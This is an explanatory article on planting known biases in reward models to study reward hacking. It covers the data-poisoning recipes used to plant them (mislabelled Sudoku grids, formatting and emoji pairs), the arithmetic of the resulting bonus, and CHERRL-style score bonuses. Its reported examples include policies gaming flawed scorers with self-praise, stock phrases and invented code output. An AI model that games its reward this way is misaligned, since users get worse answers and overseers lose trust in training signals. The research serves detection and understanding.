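# Planting Known Biases in Reward Models

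## What is a planted bias in a reward model, and what is it for?

A planted bias is a preference that experimenters deliberately build into a reward model, whose scores they use to train a language model or select its answers. The preference might be for a stock phrase, a page layout or a flattering tone. Because the experimenters already know what the flaw is, they can watch the language model learn to exploit it, record when the exploitation starts, and test whether a remedy or a detector works.

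The method grew out of a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three stages, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the model on example answers. They then train a second model to score answers, using people's comparisons of answers. Finally, they adjust the first model until its answers score well. Mistakes in the scoring model may look minor at the second stage, but the third stage trains the language model to produce answers that score well because of them.

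### From preference pairs to a policy

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. A reward model is a model that learns from many such human or AI judgements to give any single response a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

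chance that A is chosen over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the chosen response. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The formula also does not depend on why a response was chosen. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, training can raise the scores of longer responses whether or not the annotators cared about length.

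AI judges and verifiers, like reward models, score answers automatically. An AI judge is a language model that grades answers against written criteria, and a verifier is a program that checks, for example, the result of a sum. The score that training optimises is the proxy reward, whichever scorer produces it. It stands in for the true reward, the quality the designers want.

The policy is the language model that developers train to score highly, or whose outputs they select for high scores. The simplest way to optimise it is best-of-N selection. The policy generates N responses, the scorer ranks them, and the user receives the top one. This doesn't change the policy's weights.

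In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the scorer scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's weights to make the better-scoring ones more likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes two algorithms that recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the reward with the forecast of a separate "critic" model and limits how far one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so it reinforces only responses that score above the group's average.

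Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. A response's implied score is how much more probable it is under the trained policy than under the starting model.

These methods usually include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. In reinforcement learning the goal becomes the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved. The best possible policy under this goal has a simple form:

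new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

A small β lets the score dominate, and a large β keeps the policy near its starting point. Best-of-N has no β, but its divergence from the starting policy also has a known formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

### Random and systematic error

Every proxy reward has errors. Reward hacking occurs when exploiting those errors raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. How likely an error is to lead to reward hacking depends a good deal on whether the error is random or systematic.

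Random label error tends to average out. Suppose annotators pick the better response 90% of the time, and coin flips then replace a quarter of their labels. The better response still wins 80% of the comparisons, so with enough pairs a reward model can recover the right order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% random labels ranked the better response first 80% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench, close to its result without noise. With entirely random labels, it scored 53%, roughly chance.

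Noise in the score itself is also fairly benign. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked through the case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, this much true reward:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

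If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Optimisation partly selects for lucky draws, but under these assumptions the true reward keeps rising with the proxy.

A reward model's systematic errors depend on what a response contains, so a policy can learn to trigger them. For example, a phrase that the reward model overrates might appear in 2% of a policy's responses. There is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 independent responses will contain the phrase, and best-of-64 selection will tend to pick a response that does. Reinforcement learning goes further by making the policy use the phrase more often.

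In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error. They trained two small language models on long decimal sums, whose answers a program can compute, and corrupted the verifier in different ways. Randomly flipping a moderate share of verdicts slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below the level reached with an uncorrupted verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero because the models began writing Python-like code and inventing its output.

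The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. In another of their tests, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. Limiting this tolerance to one side reduced the number of wrong answers accepted at the start, but the models ended up worse. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found a similar pattern. With the amount of noise held equal, errors tied to the policy's own outputs did more harm than independent ones, and undeserved rewards did more harm than undeserved rejections.

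Random errors can also do harm, and systematic errors sometimes go unexploited. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, raised the share of incorrect annotations in training data and found that accuracy fell steadily, with no safe threshold. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, cites a case in which leaky programming tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on fresh problems, and the share of wrongly accepted solutions did not grow over 800 training steps. An error becomes a target when the policy can produce the feature that the error rewards and gains by doing so, and a planted bias is an attempt to create such an error.

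### The basic formula

In its simplest form a planted bias is one extra term:

proxy reward = true reward + bonus × feature

The feature equals 1 if the response has it and 0 otherwise. Suppose response A has a true reward of 0.8. Response B has a true reward of 0.6, but it opens with a phrase that earns a bonus of 0.5. B's proxy reward is then 1.1 and A's is still 0.8, so picking the response with the higher proxy reward selects B. The user gets a response that is 0.2 worse by true reward, but someone who sees only the proxy rewards would think it is 0.3 better.

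The bonus also limits how much worse the chosen response can be than the alternative. With a bonus of 0.5, the worse of two responses is chosen only if it has the feature and is worse by less than 0.5, so a response that is worse by 0.6 still loses.

Under reinforcement learning, the same two numbers have a larger effect. If A and B start out equally probable and β is 0.1, the best policy for the true reward would produce A about 7 times as often as B (e^2), while the best policy for the biased proxy would produce B about 20 times as often as A (e^3). Raising β to 1 reduces the second ratio to 1.35, but it also reduces the first to 1.22. The drift penalty limits both exploitation and real improvement because it doesn't distinguish between them.

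### Why plant a bias, and how

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, an environment for planting biases in AI judges. Their paper, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives three reasons to plant biases even though real reward models already have plenty. First, nobody sees the true reward in ordinary training, so a rising score may mean better answers or better exploitation of the reward model. Second, several biases act at once. If a policy's answers grow longer and more self-congratulatory while the score climbs, the score alone is not enough to tell which habit is raising it. Third, nobody knows when the exploitation began, so there is no correct answer to check a detector against.

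Planting at least partly addresses all three. The experimenters choose one feature, hold the rest of the set-up fixed, and record the feature separately from the score. The true reward is the hardest of the three to know. A program can compute it for arithmetic, but for essays or medical advice experimenters usually use the clean score instead, which is the score before the planted bonus is added.

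In an early experiment, reported in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) found it difficult to control a false association between a feature and the reward in real writing tasks, so they used Sudoku, where validity is easy to check. They trained a scorer on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones that ended in the digit 7 and were labelled "valid". No other grid ended in 7. The scorer was right on 99.3% of test grids, but the policy they trained against it soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. By comparison, 74.7% of the grids were valid when a generator only imitated the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones.

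One method that is easy to confuse with planting uses a large "gold" reward model to define the true reward and label training data for a smaller proxy. Gao and colleagues used this method in their experiments, as did Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) more recently in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The proxy's errors come from limited data and its smaller size, not from a researcher's choice.

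The other is probing, in which a researcher takes two responses that differ in one feature, perhaps by inserting a cue into one of them, and measures how much the score changes. Unlike planting, such a probe pair measures a bias that the scorer already has and leaves the scorer unchanged. PreferenceHack, a benchmark from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), uses paired responses to test reward models for known biases, with 920 evaluation examples in each of its six parts. Probing and planting also inform each other. For example, Egashira and colleagues chose keyword triggers because earlier work had shown that a single token can mislead an AI judge.

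Experimenters can plant a bias in two ways. The first is to mislabel or select training examples so that the feature is associated with approval. The reward model then learns the association, as the Sudoku scorer did. A careless annotation process might create a bias in a similar way. Because the experimenters control only the examples, they must measure afterwards how large a bonus the reward model has learned, for instance with probe pairs.

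The second way to plant a bias is to adjust the score without changing the original scorer. Experimenters detect the feature in each response and add a bonus themselves, or have the verifier accept every response that has the feature. They know the size of the bias exactly and can change it between runs. Standard DPO has no separate score during training, so a bias can be planted only through the preference pairs.

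## How is a bias planted through the preference data, and how much data does it take?

Experimenters plant a bias through the data by controlling which responses have a feature and which are labeled "chosen". They don't change the training procedure, and training determines how many points the feature adds to a response's score. A few hundred pairs among tens of thousands can be enough. The number needed depends heavily on how often the feature appears in the chosen and rejected responses in the rest of the data.

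### Three recipes

One way to plant a bias is to pick a feature, find or make bad examples that have it, and mislabel them as good. Pang and colleagues did this with their Sudoku grids. They also kept the feature out of all the other examples, so that nothing in the data contradicted the false labels.

Another method adds pairs whose two responses differ only in the feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses that contained, for example, a bulleted list and made a copy of each without the list formatting. They labelled the original as chosen and mixed these pairs into an ordinary preference dataset. Both versions have the same content, so only the format can explain the label.

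A subtler approach keeps the original pairs and their labels, and adds the feature to chosen responses more often than to rejected ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) did this with the prefix "Yes, you are right". Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) used emojis in *Selective Tie Learning*. They took pairs from a safety dataset, always treated the safe response as the better one, and inserted different numbers of one emoji into the two responses, usually more into the safe one. This doesn't make any label false, but the emoji tends to accompany the better response, as length or politeness may in ordinary data.

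### From label counts to a bonus

The Bradley-Terry formula makes it possible to predict the size of the bonus. Suppose exactly one response in each pair carries a certain phrase, and the experimenters attach it to the chosen response in 80% of pairs, regardless of how good the two responses are. If the responses are otherwise equal, a bonus of b gives the response with the phrase a chance of 1 / (1 + e^−b) of being chosen. The average loss is then

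loss = −0.8 × ln(chance) − 0.2 × ln(1 − chance)

This is lowest when the chance equals 0.8, which requires a bonus of

b = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

The result is the same when the responses differ in quality. By Bayes' rule, the phrase multiplies a response's odds of being chosen by 0.8/0.2, or 4, whatever those odds were on quality alone. A difference in Bradley-Terry scores is the logarithm of the odds, so this adds ln 4 to the score. A response that trails by one point on quality would normally win 27% of comparisons, but with the phrase it wins about 60%.

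Only pairs in which exactly one response has the feature affect the bonus, because the bonus cancels out when both responses have it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls these "mixed pairs" and uses them to define bias in annotators' preferences. According to the paper, the bias in mixed pairs predicts the direction of the learned preference if that bias is larger than the reward model's average error on those pairs.

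The size of the bonus therefore depends on how the phrase is attached. Suppose the experimenters decide separately for each response, adding the phrase to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. Only the chosen response has the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected one has it in 4%. The bonus is then ln(0.64/0.04), or 2.77, twice as large as before, although both designs can be described as "80%".

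The table below shows how the best-fitting bonus grows with the share of mixed pairs in which the chosen response has the feature.

| Share chosen | Best-fitting bonus |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite value |

The last row applies when the phrase occurs only in chosen responses. The loss on each such pair is ln(1 + e^−b), which is 0.31 for a bonus of 1, 0.007 for a bonus of 5 and 0.00005 for a bonus of 10. Every increase in the bonus lowers the loss, so no finite bonus is best. Growth slows as the bonus rises, because the gradient is proportional to the chance that the model still gives to the wrong response, which is 27% at a bonus of 1 and 0.7% at a bonus of 5. The bonus stops growing when training ends or when a penalty keeps the model's weights small, so the label counts alone cannot predict its final size. A single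 contrary example is enough to make the best-fitting bonus finite. If the phrase is on the chosen side in 499 mixed pairs and on the rejected side in one, that bonus is 6.2.

A similar calculation works for much weaker biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider whether stress changes what human annotators prefer. They multiply the share of affected labels by the size of the change. If 20% of the labels come from annotators whose chance of choosing a certain response has risen by 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises by 3 points. An increase from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the score difference. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in real annotators.

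Even a score difference of 0.12 can matter once a policy is trained to maximise the score. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the favoured response under the best policy by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

The change in the score difference also depends on the starting probability. The same 3-point increase from 90% to 93% adds 0.39. The formula gives no finite result if either probability is exactly 0 or 1, for the same reason that a phrase found only in chosen responses has no finite best bonus.

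### How common a feature is, and how well it predicts the label

The best-fitting bonus does not depend directly on how common the feature is. A phrase that appears in one response of every pair and is on the chosen side 55% of the time would get a bonus of 0.20. A phrase that appears in only 1% of pairs but is on the chosen side 95% of the time would get a bonus of 2.94, almost 15 times as large.

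Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out a more general version. They analysed DPO for a simplified policy whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features. Training such a policy amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the features of the chosen response and those of the rejected one. When score differences are small, and one feature is unrelated to the others, their solution reduces to

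bonus ≈ 2 × average difference / average squared difference

Suppose again that one response in every pair has the phrase and is chosen 80% of the time. The difference is +1 in 80% of pairs and −1 in the rest, so its average is 0.6 and its average square is 1. The bonus is then 1.2, fairly close to the exact 1.39. If only 1% of pairs contain the phrase, both averages shrink by a factor of 100 and the bonus stays at 1.2.

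A feature can also gain weight without being more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Moya and colleagues show that, in general, the feature only has to be correlated with something that does affect quality. The resulting weight may be negative. Experimenters who want the bonus that the simple arithmetic predicts should therefore add the feature independently of quality. If they add a phrase mainly to responses that win by a wide margin, the learned weight reflects both the phrase and the margin.

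Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't reduce the bias, because the model only estimates the same biased weight more precisely. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on growing amounts of data with a planted correlation, then tested it on pairs with the correlation reversed. Accuracy levelled off at around 25%, well below chance.

Frequency still matters in practice. If the true share is 80%, the standard error of the estimated bonus is about 0.25 with 100 mixed pairs and 0.025 with 10,000. A rare feature also appears in fewer training steps, so training may end before the bonus gets near its best-fitting value.

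Most importantly, a feature's frequency in the original data determines how much contrary evidence a planted bias has to overcome. Suppose experimenters add 500 pairs in which the response with the feature always wins. If the original data contain no mixed pairs, where only one response has the feature, the best-fitting bonus has no upper limit. If they contain 500 mixed pairs with evenly split labels, the response with the feature wins 75% of the combined total, and the bonus is 1.10. With 10,000 evenly split mixed pairs, the share falls to 52% and the bonus to about 0.10.

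### Two biased Sudoku scorers

The Sudoku experiments by Pang and colleagues are an early demonstration that a rare feature can be decisive. The 500 mislabelled grids ending in 7 made up only 0.05% of the first scorer's training data, but every grid in that data that ended in 7 was labelled "valid".

The scorer learned this completely. When Pang and colleagues gave it 1,000 other invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted every one. Its high accuracy on the test set did not reveal the bias, because only about one test grid in 2,000 would have ended in 7. The test set also came from the same dataset, so those grids carried the same false label and accepting them counted as correct.

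Reinforcement learning then made the rare error common. The share of the policy's grids that were valid stayed below 15%, although the average reward rose above 0.8, which would suggest a share above 80%. The generator that only imitated the positive examples did far better, although it learned from the same 500 errors. Only one in 1,000 of its training examples was an error, and imitation does not train a generator to produce errors more often than they appear in its data.

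In another Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues used no false labels. They trained the scorer on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones, both sampled at random. Of the invalid grids, 99.9% had a repeated number in the last row. A valid grid never repeats a number in a row, so a scorer could reach about 99.95% accuracy by checking only the last row, without learning any of the other rules. Their scorer reached 99.9%.

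The policy trained against this scorer soon learned to avoid repetition in the last row. The results for the first 1,500 training steps were:

| Grids produced by the policy | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repetition in the last row | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, repetition in the last row | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Of the grids without a repetition in the last row, 92.8% were invalid, yet they scored almost as well as valid ones. The training data had made a last row without repetitions look sufficient for a valid grid, when it is only necessary. Because it is necessary, unlike a final 7, someone who inspected the scorer's preferences might not have seen anything wrong.

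Pang and colleagues also found a rare feature they hadn't planted. They trained a scorer on experts' annotations of errors in translations from Chinese to English. The word "conduct" made up only 0.01% of the words and word fragments in the data, but the experts had marked about 95% of its occurrences as free of errors. A translation model trained against the scorer began inserting "conduct" into sentences where it made no sense.

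### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

Sudoku scorers are small and their task is artificial. Zhang and colleagues planted biases in a more typical reward model, built from the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several responses to each prompt. They kept the 71,600 pairs of responses whose scores differed by more than one point, then deleted those containing the format they wanted to study.

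To make the planted pairs, Zhang and colleagues took responses with bold text or lists from several chatbots and removed the formatting to create the rejected versions. They made 200 probe pairs for each format the same way and measured how often the trained reward model gave the formatted version the higher score, counting a tie as half a win. For an unbiased reward model, this rate should be about 50%.

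They report the number of pairs they added as a percentage, but it isn't entirely clear of what total. If the total is all 71,600 pairs, 0.70% is about 500. Elsewhere in the paper, deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data, leaving roughly 30,800 pairs. If the total is those remaining pairs, 0.70% is about 215. The table gives both estimates. Except in the row without planted pairs, the results for bold text and lists come from separate reward models.

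| Planted pairs added | Approximate number | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 40 or 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 110 or 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 215 or 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 430 or 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

On either estimate, very few of the training pairs were planted. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs, so at 0.70% each batch contained about one planted pair on average. That was enough to raise the reward model's preference for bold text by 30 percentage points.

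The smallest dose produced most of the effect for lists, and ten times as much data added only 8 points. The preference for bold text barely changed at first, then rose by 22 points when the dose doubled from 0.35% to 0.70%. With only 200 probe pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain, but the large increases are well beyond that margin.

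Zhang and colleagues also planted both biases in one reward model. They used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs because the bold bias tended to dominate when the amounts were equal. With 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs, the reward model preferred bold text 83.0% of the time and lists 80.0% of the time. Each bias was about as strong as when it was planted alone.

These results fit the arithmetic. After the deletions, only the planted pairs contained the format, and the formatted version always won. The best-fitting bonus was therefore unlimited at every dose, and the increases in the table probably reflect how far training had raised the bonus. If the original data had contained thousands of formatted responses among both the preferred and the rejected responses, a few hundred extra pairs would probably have had less effect. The "less than 1%" finding therefore applies to filtered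 data and doesn't show that the same dose would noticeably bias an ordinary dataset.

Ordinary data can produce a bias as strong as a planted one. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model in the same way but left the formatted responses in, it preferred bold text in 89.0% of probe pairs and lists in 92.5%. The strongest planted bias toward bold text was 88.0%.

Deleting formatted responses may not always have removed the bias completely. The reward model with no planted pairs still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as evidence that filtering isn't enough. The preference may come from the starting model, which already used a lot of bold text in its own answers. But 57.5% is barely outside the margin of error, and in a later test in the same paper, a reward model trained without any pairs that contained bold text or lists preferred bold text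 49.0% of the time. The 57.5% result may therefore reflect a small leftover bias or chance.

The percentages also show only how often the formatted version scored higher, not how large the bonus was. If the two responses in each pair were otherwise equal and the format always added 0.01 points, the formatted version would score higher 100% of the time. A result of 88% suggests that the effect of the format varied between responses, or that removing it changed the score in other ways.

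Removing list markers can also leave awkward text, which the reward model may have partly learned to penalise. The probe pairs came from the same procedure as the planted pairs, so they couldn't distinguish this from a preference for lists. A stricter test would compare lists and prose that were each written from scratch.

### Other ways of varying the dose

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted features in either 10% or 90% of the training data for arithmetic, questions about a document, and instructions such as writing exactly two sentences. In one dataset, an irrelevant date appeared only in the correct answers. The team trained 162 models in total, starting from Llama models of three sizes and using DPO, plain imitation of the chosen answers, or KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually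 as good or bad.

The higher dose often reduced accuracy. The largest drop came in a document task in which the chosen response was always "no answer". But in arithmetic, where the planted features included common words such as "the" and "number", accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

The arithmetic of the bonus suggests one reason for these mixed results. In the datasets with a planted word or date, the feature appeared only in chosen responses, even at the 10% dose. It therefore predicted the chosen response perfectly wherever it occurred, and raising the dose to 90% made it more common but no more predictive. The kind of feature probably mattered too, because a policy can add the word "number" to every solution and still get the sum right, but one that always replies "no answer" will fail most questions. Shuieh and colleagues measured the policies' accuracy, so their results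 show how much harm the planted features did, not how strongly the policies had learned to favour them.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 natural preference pairs from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one response was structured, for example as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If these features were unrelated to quality, the best-fitting bonuses would be 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon, both far smaller than the bonus from a planted feature that always wins.

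Models trained on such data can still have consistent preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of probe pairs. Even a small bonus can decide most comparisons between otherwise similar responses, so this rate doesn't necessarily mean that training exaggerated the annotators' taste. People also tended to prefer the structured versions, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon, where the imbalance in the training data was much smaller, they differed on more than half. In natural data, structure and jargon may go together with other qualities that annotators value, so the counts are only a rough guide to the bonus. Experimenters who plant a bias can avoid this problem by attaching the feature at random.

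Some pairs also change the reward model more than others, so the number of pairs is an incomplete measure of the dose. For example, experimenters can try to weaken a bias by adding "ties", pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the feature and whose labels they assign at random. If the mixed pairs have an 80% share, adding an equal number of ties lowers the combined share to 65% and the bonus from 1.39 to 0.62. That calculation treats all ties alike, but a tie weakens the bias more when the gap between the model's scores for its two responses is larger, and has no effect when the scores are equal.

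To test this idea, Moya and colleagues used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter language model to choose between hotels. They had planted a correlation between a hotel's quality and irrelevant details such as the age of the building. They then trained the model again with 500 ties added, and tested it on hotels with the correlation reversed. The model chose the better hotel 74.6% of the time when the ties were selected at random, and 92.1% of the time when they were the 500 with the largest score gaps. In the emoji experiment, the same comparison gave 59.3% and 68.4%.

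## How is a bias added directly to the reward score, and is the rest of the score then true?

Experimenters can also leave the scorer unchanged and plant a bias by adding a bonus to its score, as Wang and colleagues do in CHERRL. This sets the exact size of the planted bias, but it doesn't make the rest of the score true, because that part still comes from a language model with its own biases.

### Two judges and a bonus

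In CHERRL, one judge grades each response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that prompt. Its grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the clean score. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature and returns a flag: 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on

proxy reward = clean score + α × flag

where α is the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main experiments and also tried 0.3 and 1.0. They planted four biases, one per training run.

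| Bias | What earns the bonus | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Specific words | "empower", or a closing line with "feel free" |
| Tone | Blessing phrases | A warm, reassuring sign-off |
| Self-praise | Explicit praise of the response itself | A final remark that the answer meets the user's needs |
| Format | A specific structure | A response built in exactly three parts |

They tried each bias on two datasets. One is VerInstruct, which Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built in *VerIF* to train models to follow instructions. It contains about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, such as a length limit, a required keyword or a style. The other is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria.

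HealthBench criteria have points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors. The score is the number of points earned divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a rubric offers 9, 6 and 5 points for three pieces of advice and deducts 8 for a dangerous error. If a response gives the first two pieces of advice and makes the error, its score is (9 + 6 − 8)/20, or 0.35. On this rubric, a bonus of 0.5 equals 10 points, more than any single criterion.

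Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Both judges were copies of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies on the clean score alone.

Under GRPO, even a small bonus can have a large effect on prompts where the judge gives the responses similar scores, because the algorithm divides each score by the standard deviation of its group. Suppose one response in a group of eight has the feature and all eight have the same clean score. That response is then 2.65 standard deviations above the group's average, whether the bonus α is 0.5 or 0.01. If the clean scores instead have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to the feature, its average advantage is about 1.7 with α = 0.5 and 0.4 with α = 0.1.

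### What the gap measures

A response's proxy reward exceeds its clean score by α if the second judge flags it, and by nothing otherwise. Averaging over all the responses at one training step gives

average proxy reward − average clean score = α × share of responses flagged

If the second judge flags 80% of responses and α is 0.5, the average gap is 0.4. The clean judge's mistakes cancel because they appear in both scores. The formula would fail only if something capped the sum. With a cap at 1, for example, a response with a clean score of 0.8 could gain at most 0.2.

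The gap measures how widely the policy exploits the bonus, not how much harm this does. The table below compares two invented policies that started from the same point.

| | Share flagged | Clean score | Proxy reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Policy A | 80% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Policy B | 80% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Policy A might have learned to end good medical advice with "feel free to ask", while policy B might have replaced advice with self-praise. Only the clean score distinguishes them. The bonus may have harmed even policy A, because the same training without it might have raised the policy's clean score to 0.70. Measuring harm therefore requires both the clean score and a comparison run without the bonus.

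The gap also depends on the accuracy of the second judge. If 80% of responses have the feature, a judge that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 76.4% of all responses, so the gap is 0.382 instead of 0.4. The policy still receives a bonus of exactly α times the flag, but the flag doesn't perfectly match the feature. A policy could also learn to write responses that trigger the flag without having the feature, which would widen the gap too.

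### Dating the start of exploitation

Wang and colleagues use the gap to decide when exploitation begins. They need a date partly because they want to test an agent that searches training logs for reward hacking. Their rule combines two measurements, each averaged over a window of five training steps:

- the gap between the average proxy reward and the average clean score
- the share of high-scoring responses that have the planted feature, where "high-scoring" means a proxy reward of at least 0.99

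The candidate onset is the first step at which the gap and the feature share both reach their thresholds. Since no single threshold is obviously right, Wang and colleagues use three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the feature share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 candidate onsets. They take the most common candidate as the onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie, and use the earliest and latest candidates to form an interval around it. The interval was 4 steps wide for the lexical bias on HealthBench and 142 steps wide for the format bias on VerInstruct, where the policy adopted the structure gradually.

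The formula for the gap converts the first threshold into a share of flagged responses. With α = 0.5, gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 mean that the second judge has flagged 16%, 20% and 24% of all responses. A gap of 0.10 corresponds to 33% of responses when α is 0.3 and 10% when α is 1.0. If Wang and colleagues kept the same thresholds in runs with different values of α, a larger bonus would have produced an earlier onset even if the policy had adopted the feature at the same pace.

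The second measurement is partly protected from the second judge's errors, because it uses fixed pattern-matching rules instead of the judge's flag. But the bonus still affects which responses count as high-scoring. With α = 0.5, a flagged response needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, while an unflagged one needs 0.99. Suppose 60% of responses reach 0.49 and 30% reach 0.99, whether or not they have the feature. If 20% of all responses have the feature and the second judge flags exactly those, they make up 33% of the high-scoring group. The feature is therefore usually more common in this group than among all responses.

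Neither measurement requires the clean score to fall or stall, so the rule doesn't fully test for reward hacking. It could give an onset for policy A in the table above, even though that policy's clean score improved. The rule identifies when exploitation of the bonus becomes widespread, which may happen before any harm or without it.

Five of the paper's authors checked whether people could see the planted features. They labelled 120 responses from four runs, choosing equal numbers from before, around and after the onset. For each response, they judged whether the feature was absent, emerging or dominant, without knowing its training step or score. On average, two annotators gave the same label 85% of the time, and all five agreed on 85 of the 120 responses.

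This is good evidence that people can recognise the features consistently. It is weaker evidence for the dates, because the published statistics measure agreement between annotators, not whether the labels changed at the onset. The annotators also didn't judge whether the responses had become worse. Wang and colleagues describe the dates as operational references and caution against treating them as absolute human ground truth.

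### Which kinds of ground truth are reliable?

Experimenters build only the false part of the score, the bonus, so the rest is not guaranteed to be the true reward. How far to trust the rest depends on where it comes from, and experiments on biased rewards use sources of very different quality.

The ideal is a setting simple enough to specify completely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a model with a handful of possible outputs, each with a stated probability, true reward and proxy reward. As optimisation of one flawed proxy grew stronger, the average true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40. These figures involve no measurement error, but a short list of outputs is far simpler than the range of text a language model can produce.

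For real models, an exact checker is the best source of a true score. Pang and colleagues had one for Sudoku, where a program can decide whether any grid is valid, even one the experimenters didn't expect. This matters because training against a flawed reward tends to produce unusual outputs. Some writing instructions are just as easy to check. Peng and colleagues inspected the short programs that test VerInstruct's length, format and keyword constraints, and found almost no errors.

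CHERRL takes its clean score from a language-model judge even on VerInstruct, and this may make the score less accurate. Peng and colleagues compared several ways of checking responses, using pairs in which the worse response broke only a length, format or keyword constraint. Code identified the better response in 60.6% of pairs, the reasoning model QwQ-32B in 31.5%, and Qwen2.5-72B in 19.7%. Both models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties counted as failures. Both are older than Qwen3.5-27B, which may do better. Running the code alongside the judge would show how inaccurate the clean score is on these constraints.

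An answer key is the next best source. It shows whether a final answer is correct, but not whether the explanation is clear or the reasoning sound. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used maths problems with known answers to test reward models for length bias. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words and the unpadded ones 171. They reasoned that an unbiased reward model should prefer the padded version to the incorrect answer as often as it prefers the unpadded one. The answer key justifies that test, but it can't show how much the padding reduced the quality of the answer.

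A language-model judge can grade almost anything, including tone and medical usefulness, but its grades are only estimates. One way around this is to treat the judge's grades as correct by definition, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model. The results then concern what that model scores highly, which may differ from what people prefer.

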